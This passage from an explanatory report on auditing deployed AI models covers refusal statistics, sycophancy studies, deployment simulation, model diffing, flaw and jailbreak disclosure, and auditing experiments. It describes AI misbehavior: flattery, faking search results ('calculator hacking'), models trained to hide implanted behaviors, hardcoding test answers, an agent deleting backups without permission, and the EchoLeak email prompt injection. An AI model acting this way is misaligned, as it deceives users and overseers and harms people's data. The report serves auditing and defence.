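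Output statistics include conversations that nobody complained about, but auditors can find a problem in them only if someone measured the right thing. The A/B tests of GPT-4o measured users' approval and missed the flattery. A statistic can also change for reasons unrelated to misbehavior. Suppose an assistant refuses 10% of medical questions and 1% of everything else. If medical questions rise from 10% to 15% of its conversations during a flu outbreak, the overall refusal rate rises from 1.9% to 2.35%. An auditor might wrongly blame a new version released that week, but could avoid this mistake by giving the old and new versions the same questions.

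### How an average hides a rare behavior

An average can also stay almost the same when something serious changes. Suppose the assistant refused no questions about insulin doses before an update and refuses half of them afterward. If these questions make up 0.1% of conversations, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, for example from 2% to 2.05%.

By the earlier formula for comparing two versions, an auditor would need about 1.25 million conversations from each to detect this rise. That is enough only if nothing else affects the rate. If the mix of questions changes the rate by a tenth of a percentage point from week to week, more conversations won't help.

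The fault is obvious in the insulin questions alone. With 12 from each version, the auditor would expect about six refusals from the new version and none from the old, and would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An auditor who can't select conversations by topic in advance could sort a random sample of about 12,000, which would contain about 12 insulin questions. This sample is about a hundredth of the size needed to detect the change in the overall refusal rate.

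Real rates drift, often by more while a single model is in use than when a new model replaces it. But Williams and colleagues found that among the largest changes in the ChatGPT data, those between models were bigger than those within a model. A large jump after a release is therefore better evidence against the new model than a small jump.

### Splitting the data by setting

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) contains a real example of a misleading average. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic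 ones.

Anthropic then split the conversations by whether the user had pushed back against Claude's answers. The rate was 18% with pushback and 9% without. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for the high rate on that topic. But if pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, or most of the gap has another cause, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel.

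Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write training scenarios about relationships. It then had new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the scenarios, because other parts of the training changed too.

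### How many splits produce false alarms

An auditor who doesn't suspect insulin has to split the outputs in many ways. Twenty topics, ten languages and five product settings give 1,000 combinations. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of them would seem to have changed even if nothing had.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each combination is tested at 0.005%. The auditor would then need about 30 insulin questions from each version instead of 12. A developer with millions of conversations could collect that many.

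The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the share of false alarms among the reported changes. For each combination, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and ranks the combinations from lowest to highest p-value. The auditor can report the first 40 out of 1,000 at the 5% level if the 40th has a p-value of at most 5% × 40/1,000, or 0.2%. On average, no more than about 5% of the reported changes should be false alarms. This suits an audit in which somebody will investigate each reported change anyway.

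No correction helps if the groups are too broad. If the auditor's list has "medicine" but not "insulin", and medicine makes up 10% of conversations, the refusal rate in that group rises by only half a percentage point.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that builds the list of topics from the conversations, so an auditor doesn't have to write it by hand, and keeps the conversations' text from analysts. Claude notes the topic, language, number of turns and other features of each conversation. The system groups similar conversations, and Claude gives each group a title and summary that leave out private details. Analysts see a group only if it contains enough users or conversations.

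Clio can reveal a pattern that can't be seen in any single conversation. In September 2024 it exposed a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation was within Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were all using similar prompts.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its misuse filters. Clio's ratings of which groups of conversations were worrying mostly matched the filters' ratings, with a correlation of 0.71, and the places where they differed helped reveal filter errors. The filters had sometimes missed forbidden content when users asked for a translation. They had also wrongly flagged people asking for advice on their own résumés and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

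The minimum group size protects users' privacy, but a fault affecting only a handful of people may never appear as a result. A group titled "comparing investment funds" also wouldn't reveal that the assistant favors Northmere. To find that, an analyst would have to ask which company each answer ranked first.

Analysts can ask such questions with the current version of the system, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Claude answers the question for every conversation, and the analyst sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each.

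The pilot showed that a poorly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and that the error is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on the public WildChat collection, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. An auditor could ask the same question in two wordings and distrust the result if the percentages differ a lot.

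Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These were less than 5% of the categories in each study, but they would be the most useful ones to an outside auditor looking for jailbreaks.

### From a word count to a cause in training

OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to a reward in training after it split the word count by setting and found that most of them came from the Nerdy personality. OpenAI points out that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread the mentions more evenly across settings.

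The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from other settings. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward encouraged playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. The model's answers then became examples for further training, which strengthened the habit in every setting. When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that the model was overusing raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

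Later events fit this explanation. Mentions of goblins and gremlins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. OpenAI never offered that personality publicly with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its account doesn't mention retraining a model with only the reward removed, which would be the most direct test of the cause.

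This investigation was easier because the word "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers, so even a slight tendency to overuse it doubles or triples the count. The same number of extra uses of "however" would have gone unnoticed because that word is already common.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

A developer who waits for these counts to change in public use will find a fault only after users have met it. The method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation produces the counts before release:

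1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and delete everything after each one.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model counts known kinds, following instructions that the researchers then leave unchanged.
5. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

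Both models answer the same messages, so a flu outbreak can't explain a difference between them.

The researchers used about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates. OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all the models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

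| Misbehavior | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicated was false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast is impressive because it predicted that a serious fault would triple. In the last three cases, the researchers forecast a fall, but the rate rose. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was closer than a guess of no change only 11 times. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and was closer in 8 of them.

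To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 re-answer messages from its own real conversations. The rates still differed from the real ones, so the simulation must have differed from the actual product. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The audit for unknown misbehavior has had one success so far. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. When they later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it detected this behavior. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. But they already knew about it, and it was relatively common, so the result is weak evidence that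 the audit would find rarer misbehavior. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it would miss harm that develops over a long conversation.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. In the best version, this model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses, and read-only network services. A judge saw a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%. Using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the researchers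 forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Outside auditors can try the chat version with public data. In 63.9% of cases, forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations per model correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. This accuracy is enough to suggest where to look first, but not to confirm a small change.

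### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Most of these statistics require someone to choose a word or category in advance. Software can instead compare two versions of a model and suggest what changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this using only the models' answers. They sort prompts into groups and give them to both versions. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and describes how the versions differ. Another uses that description to score new answers without being told which version wrote them. The description passes if the scores separate the two versions after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits false alarms.

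To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities and asked it questions meant for the others. The method identified the right personality in every run. The test was easy because the instruction affected answers to nearly every kind of question.

The researchers also studied real changes to models. In one case, they edited ten facts in a model, including one about the capital of Albania. The edited model often brought up Albanian or Soviet politics when asked about something else. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no change.

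In another case, developers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality, none of the 135 descriptions passed. With prompts that asked the model to continue a text about particular people or things, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and those descriptions showed that the model had become vaguer and less accurate. The result from the personality prompts is reassuring about false alarms, but an auditor who used only those prompts would have missed the damage. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. It would find the insulin fault only if the prompts mentioned insulin.

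*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of looking for changes too small to appear in a model's answers. Like the cartridge in the owl and Fanta experiment, the method uses slight differences in word probabilities on unrelated text. The software runs the original model and the retrained one on the first 30 words or word pieces of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 possible next words whose scores rose most after retraining. The words that appear on the most lists are clues to what the model learned.

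The researchers tried this on a model with 52 implanted false beliefs about what AI graders reward, such as that they prefer recipes with chocolate. The model was also trained to hide these beliefs. The top words included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", and the list as a whole pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The choice of text mattered here too. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up color names, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

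These words are domain leads. An auditor who sees "chocolate" can ask the model for a curry recipe and check the ingredients, but can't tell from the word alone whether the model adds chocolate or avoids it. The researchers matched the words to a list of 52 beliefs they already had. An auditor without that list would have to work out which words mattered.

Rare behaviors may need a stronger method. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model during text generation, so behaviors that training made slightly more likely appear much more often. Kocher and colleagues point out that the exaggeration needed to reveal a very faint change can turn the text into nonsense.

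Outside auditors seldom have access to the word probabilities or internal workings that many of these methods require, but this may limit them less than one would expect. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences between models did about as well as one that reads the models' internal activity.

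How well these comparisons work also depends on how researchers implanted the behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used the 56 AuditBench models to test a method that isolates the strongest pattern in the changes to a model's parameters. The method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behavior from invented documents, but hardly helped with models that had learned it from example conversations. An auditor usually doesn't know which of these two kinds of training a real model's training resembles more.

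Comparing versions may still need another lead to work well. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, auditors had to distinguish a model with a hidden harmful behavior from a nearly identical harmless one. With language models, the effective methods required some hint about the behavior. Given a hint such as a complaint about chocolate in a curry, the auditor would know which word on the list to test first.

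## What a flaw report must contain for an auditor to use it

A user who notices odd behavior, such as chocolate in a curry recipe, rarely audits the model, so someone has to tell an auditor, and important details often get lost. A flaw report is a structured account of an AI system's fault, sent to someone who can act on it. People in software security have had decades to work out what such reports should contain and who should receive them, and most proposals for AI start from their procedure.

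### How software companies handle reports

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the maker.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw to confirm it.
3. The maker writes and releases a fix. Meanwhile the finder keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period, often 90 days.
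4. The finder or the maker publishes a description, with an identifier that everyone can use for this flaw.

The identifier usually comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalog started in 1999 and managed by the nonprofit MITRE. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database also lists the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score. A company can check whether its own software is listed, and two people who cite the same identifier know they mean the same flaw.

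When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the work as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

Some AI flaws fit this procedure well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal the recipient's private data. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and it received the identifier CVE-2025-32711. But EchoLeak was a security hole in one company's product, and many faults this report covers are neither security holes nor limited to one product.

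### Why many AI flaws fit badly

A single crash is usually enough to show that ordinary software needs fixing, but models are expected to make some mistakes, so one mistake may not count as a flaw. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to its developer, while a report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

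The reporter and the developer may also disagree about what the model should do. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's stated purpose and limits, so nobody can show a violation unless the purpose and limits are stated. The same output can be a flaw in one product and not in another. If a developer releases a raw model for other companies to build on and warns that it can produce hate speech, an example of hate speech reveals nothing new. If a developer releases a finished chatbot and says that a filter blocks hate speech, the same example shows that the filter failed.

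An outsider may be unable to reproduce the fault, because a company can change the model behind its website without any visible sign. If the company fixes the fault, the reporter may have no way to show that it ever existed.

Finally, one flaw can affect many companies. A jailbreak may work on models from different developers that share no code, and a fault in one model can reappear in every product built on it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. If the reporter stops after the first form, the other 11 organizations don't get the lead.

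### What reviewers rejected at a hacking conference

Cattell and colleagues proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. The developer would publish the model's purpose and limits, and a reporter would submit inputs and outputs that violate them. Software could then rerun the inputs when the report arrives and after each update. If the developer rejected a report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the reporter wasn't allowed to see. The panel could also accept reports about a popular use that the developer hadn't planned for.

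An event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested some of these ideas in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people searched for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The reviewers paid $7,400 in rewards. They sent most reports back at the first check. The most common reason was that a report gave one example of a known kind of failure without evidence that the failure was systematic.

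Suppose a developer says that its filter misses 2% of harmful requests. Eight harmful answers in 400 attempts are consistent with that claim, because eight is the expected number. But if the reporter made only 100 attempts, chosen in advance, eight misses would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests if the claim were true. The reviewers could tell these cases apart because the event's software recorded every prompt and answer, including failed attempts.

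One participant, a security engineer, began by submitting single prompts that got past the safeguards, as security researchers normally do. The reviewers introduced rewards of $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic failures, but they received so many jailbreaks that they soon stopped paying $50 for them. After several conversations with the reviewers, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total. This suggests that reporters can learn to supply better evidence if someone explains what is missing, though explaining it took a lot of the reviewers' time.

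Another participant found a fault in the documentation, which described OLMo as suitable for all common uses. The participant showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The reviewers then excluded legal advice from the stated uses. OLMo could presumably still give the same bad advice, so an auditor should check whether a fix changed the model or only its description.

The event also showed why a report should describe the whole system. OLMo came with a separate filter, WildGuard, which the organizers had expected to insert a refusal whenever it detected a harmful request. While handling the reports, they discovered that it only prompted OLMo to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. An auditor who tested OLMo with a filter that inserted refusals itself could have failed to reproduce a flaw that had been reported accurately.

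Research on ordinary software has found a similar gap between what reporters send and what developers need. In a 2008 survey of developers and users of Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, Bettenburg and colleagues found that most developers valued steps to reproduce the bug, records of where the program failed, and test cases. Users found these three the hardest to provide. With a language model, the steps to reproduce are the complete input and settings, and the closest thing to a test case is a set of inputs with a count of failures. A record of where the program failed has no real equivalent for the model itself, which makes the other two more important.

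In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a standard report that, for faults in a model's outputs, should state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. They also propose a central organization to pass reports to every affected company, and a promise from developers not to sue researchers who follow the rules.

### Twelve forms and an attempt to connect them

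FLARE-AI is an attempt to put this into practice. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organizations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. They identified five recurring problems.

| Problem | Example from the survey |
|---|---|
| Reporters can't find the right form or learn how it works | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms |
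| Organizations accept different flaws and sort them differently | Google's reward program covers three of its four categories of prompt attack |
| Forms collect different information | The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53 |
| Recipients seldom coordinate | There is little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors |
| Reporters get little guidance on material that is illegal to possess | Only the AI Incident Database's form gives guidance on child sexual abuse material |

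Only two forms, from CERT and Google, include a question about whether the flaw is already public. Recipients told the researchers that they need this information to decide what is urgent, since attackers may already be using a public flaw. Organizations that coordinate disclosure also recommended a field for whether the reporter has told another company. An auditor needs both answers, because five reports that copy one social media post are much weaker evidence than five independent discoveries, and a company that has already investigated the flaw may know what triggers it.

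A person filling in FLARE-AI's form first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the software directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The answers to the first two questions determine which further fields appear.

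The form's six required fields are the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Optional fields can bring the total to 30. They include contact details, a session number that the developer can use to find its logs, steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, evidence files, and the policy that the behavior may violate. The reporter can also rate the severity separately for one person and for society, because mild flattery may hardly matter to one user but do real damage across millions.

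The form has only six required fields, which was a compromise. Security researchers warned that a long form would discourage people from reporting, while the recipients wanted more detail. The optional fields contain most of what an auditor needs to build a test, so a report without them may be little more useful than a complaint, except that it names the system and can reach more people.

A completed form can also be misleading. In the example that Longpre and colleagues published, a researcher used OpenAI's API to extract part of a model's internal parameters. The affected-version field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the specific results in the description are for two other models, ada and babbage. The prevalence field contains only the word "uncommon". An auditor who sorted reports by these fields and skipped the description could easily test the wrong model.

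FLARE-AI produces the report in a format that software can read and suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. If the reporter chooses CERT, experts there can check whether other companies' products have the same weakness, arrange fixes and issue CVE identifiers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When the system launched on July 1, 2026, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly, so in most cases the reporter had to download the file and send it.

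Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Making reports easier to send could increase the number of near-identical ones. Security researchers warned about this while FLARE-AI was being designed and suggested software that groups reports by meaning, because jailbreaks often differ by only a few words. An auditor would want to keep every variant in a group, because the variants are ready-made evidence of which rewordings work.

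### Logs, system details and tools

A chatbot's fault may be visible in one exchange, but the cause of an agent's misbehavior may be in any step of a long task. Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of data about each incident. They would put some of it in the report and have the developer keep the more sensitive data for investigators.

| Kind of data | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
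| Activity logs | The relevant parts, without private information | Every input and output of the model and the software around it, with times |
| System details | The exact version, settings such as the degree of randomness, and links to public documents | Training methods and data, a list of changes in each version, and a way to rerun the incident |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, and what the agent could do with it | The agent's requests, the tool's replies and errors, and the tool's state before and after |

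Information about tools can keep an auditor from blaming the wrong component. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant that looks up customers' past orders before recommending anything. The order system limits requests, and the assistant gives generic advice when it reaches the limit. An auditor who saw only the conversation might suspect the model or its latest update, but the order system's error message would reveal the problem immediately.

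Logs can also help an auditor distinguish between causes that produce the same visible behavior. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot may have failed to recognize that the hidden commands came from an untrusted source, or it may have recognized this and obeyed anyway. Public notices about the flaw don't show which happened. An auditor would investigate the first explanation by testing whether Copilot can distinguish the user's words from text in an email, and the second by testing whether it follows instructions it has already identified as untrusted. The model's written reasoning would help the auditor choose between them, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

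Ezell and colleagues found that public incident databases lack all three kinds of data. Developers have the data but usually don't share it, and they may not store it for long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. An auditor who learns of an incident from a newspaper two months later may therefore find that the logs no longer exist.

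For this reason Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions. But longer storage would expose more private conversations if somebody broke into the system, so it is hard to justify for every user. A user who reports a fault promptly, with the conversation's ID, gives the developer a reason to save that one record.

### What governments require and who can read it

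Governments can require information that people could leave off a voluntary form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers serious incidents with the most capable models. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it meets the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, a company that has signed the code must report the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrections, and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

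This covers much of what Ezell and colleagues ask for, including a cause, which outsiders can rarely establish. The signatories must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them, so a good outside report could lead to an official one. But when Ezell and colleagues examined a late draft of the code, the EU had not explained how to analyze a root cause or what evidence to use, so a company could satisfy the wording with a general account that no auditor could test.

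Evidence can disappear before a company knows it will be needed. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission therefore expects companies to record relevant information continuously. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice, and a company's lawyers may be unsure too when they decide how much to write.

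California's SB 53 requires much less detail. A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services must include the date of the incident, the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Members of the public can also report incidents, so an outside auditor could use this route when a developer doesn't respond. But the law is aimed at severe events, and a chatbot leaving out a fund's fees is unlikely to count as one.

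Outside auditors can't expect to read the reports in either place. The European reports go to the authorities, and the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. California officials may share them with the governor, lawmakers, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send lawmakers a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly overview would probably be about as useful to an auditor as an incident database.

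### Why jailbreak reports often go nowhere

A jailbreak report can be too dangerous to post online, for example if it contains a working method for getting instructions for a chemical weapon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that people who find such jailbreaks often have no good alternative. Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

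Researchers found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran reward programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but people had to apply to join. Participants had to sign a secrecy agreement, and Anthropic's covered even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed. It was unclear whether a participant could tell another developer that the same jailbreak worked on its model. The companies also judged the severity of each report by rules that the person submitting it couldn't see.

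Other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, either had no program for reporting security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. SpaceXAI gave an email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, including one for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

Google has defended its approach by saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and the retrained filter that Peng and colleagues tested came close to doing so. Even if a full solution takes years, that is a weak reason to refuse the report. The buttons let a user flag one bad answer but not describe the method that produced it,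 which an auditor needs in order to find others like it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers understate the severity of jailbreaks to protect their reputations, and ignore some reports because a written record could help someone sue them. These incentives are real, but the essay offers little direct evidence that they explain particular decisions, and a safety team could also fail to respond because it is overworked.

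Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that reporting can be more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The program pays no rewards and covers only these jailbreaks. Anthropic created it after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a public scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are.

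Barton-Cooper and Gleave want all developers to offer similar channels year-round, and eventually want an independent organization to grade reports and alert every affected company at once. They accept that harmful outputs and complete prompts should stay secret. That limit seems sensible, but it means an outside auditor might learn only that a certain type of jailbreak worked and when the developer fixed it. The auditor could still write new examples of that type and test them on other models.

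### A bad report, rewritten

Suppose a user of the assistant that deletes backups sends its developer this message: "Your AI wiped my backups for no reason. Fix it before it ruins someone." The developer learns that something serious happened but not where to look. A usable report of the same event could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Desktop assistant, version 4.2, Windows app, default settings, used in Ireland |
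| Time and record | October 6, 2026, 2:20 p.m., with the task ID |
| What happened | While reorganizing a customer database, the assistant deleted the backup folder without asking |
| What should have happened | The developer's rules require permission before the assistant deletes a user's files |
| Full input | Instructions and log attached, with customer names replaced |
| Tools | File manager and command line, both with permission to delete; a "disk almost full" warning appeared just before the deletion |
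| How to reproduce it | Copy the attached test machine, fill its disk to 95% and give the same instructions |
| How often | 11 deletions in 100 runs with the disk 95% full, none in 100 runs with it half empty; all 200 logs attached |
| Other systems | No deletions in 100 runs with another company's assistant |
| Who knows | Reported only to the developer; not public |
| Not known | Whether it happens in tasks that don't involve databases |

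The auditor can now plan the work. Eleven deletions in 100 runs suggest that the true rate under these conditions is probably between 6% and 19%. Even at 6%, 49 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. The runs with a half-empty disk show that free space matters, so the auditor can vary it in smaller steps to find where the deletions begin. The last line suggests that the auditor next fill the disk during another task, such as sorting photos.

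Few users could run 300 tests, and they shouldn't need to. The user could still have copied the task ID, saved the instructions and mentioned the warning about the disk. The developer could use the ID to find the version, the tools and the log, and run the tests itself. An auditor who receives only the angry message should ask for the task ID the same day, before the developer's system deletes the log.

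## When a lead sends the audit the wrong way

A lead can be accurate and still make an audit worse. An auditor who follows the report on the deleted backups will look at database work and full disks, and may never notice that the same assistant also emails customer files to the wrong people. Other leads are wrong. Researchers can measure the damage in experiments where they know the right answer.

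### Clues that helped and clues that hurt

Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 AuditBench models partly to compare auditing tools. They implanted each of 14 behaviors in four models. Two of the four learned the behavior from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. They then trained every model not to admit its behavior, using a stronger method on half of them.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 setups it also had one extra tool. It ended each run by naming ten possible behaviors, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each setup had 896 runs, 16 on each target model. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

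Some tools gave the agent clues that worked much like a lead. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. In one model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15 of 16 runs, and across all the models the autoencoder helped very little.

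Another tool gave the agent ready-made test results. The researchers ran Petri's 106 standard scenarios on each target model and let the agent read summaries of the 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations. Overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, so the fall in the average is somewhat uncertain. The change in what the agents found is much clearer:

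| Implanted behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Agents that read the summaries questioned the target model about a third as often. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri's standard scenarios mostly offer chances for serious sabotage, which was mostly unrelated to the 14 behaviors. The summaries could therefore be accurate and still lead the agents away from a fault they would have found on their own.

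False clues did more damage. One tool altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have. Agents investigated these false confessions, and their success rate fell to 22.3%. On the models hardest to audit, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Having the evidence but missing the answer

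Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one, because there are so many. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its program. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model becomes more excited as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

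*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in simulated biology. AI agents ran experiments on invented organisms to find one hidden fault in a network of 20 genes. For organisms in which experiments could rule out a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions. They named the right cause in only 30% of those sessions.

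The researchers then gave models the full record of an investigation and two possible causes. When the models were also told what results to expect from each cause, they chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, they were right 51% to 74% of the time. They could read the evidence but had trouble working out what results each cause would produce.

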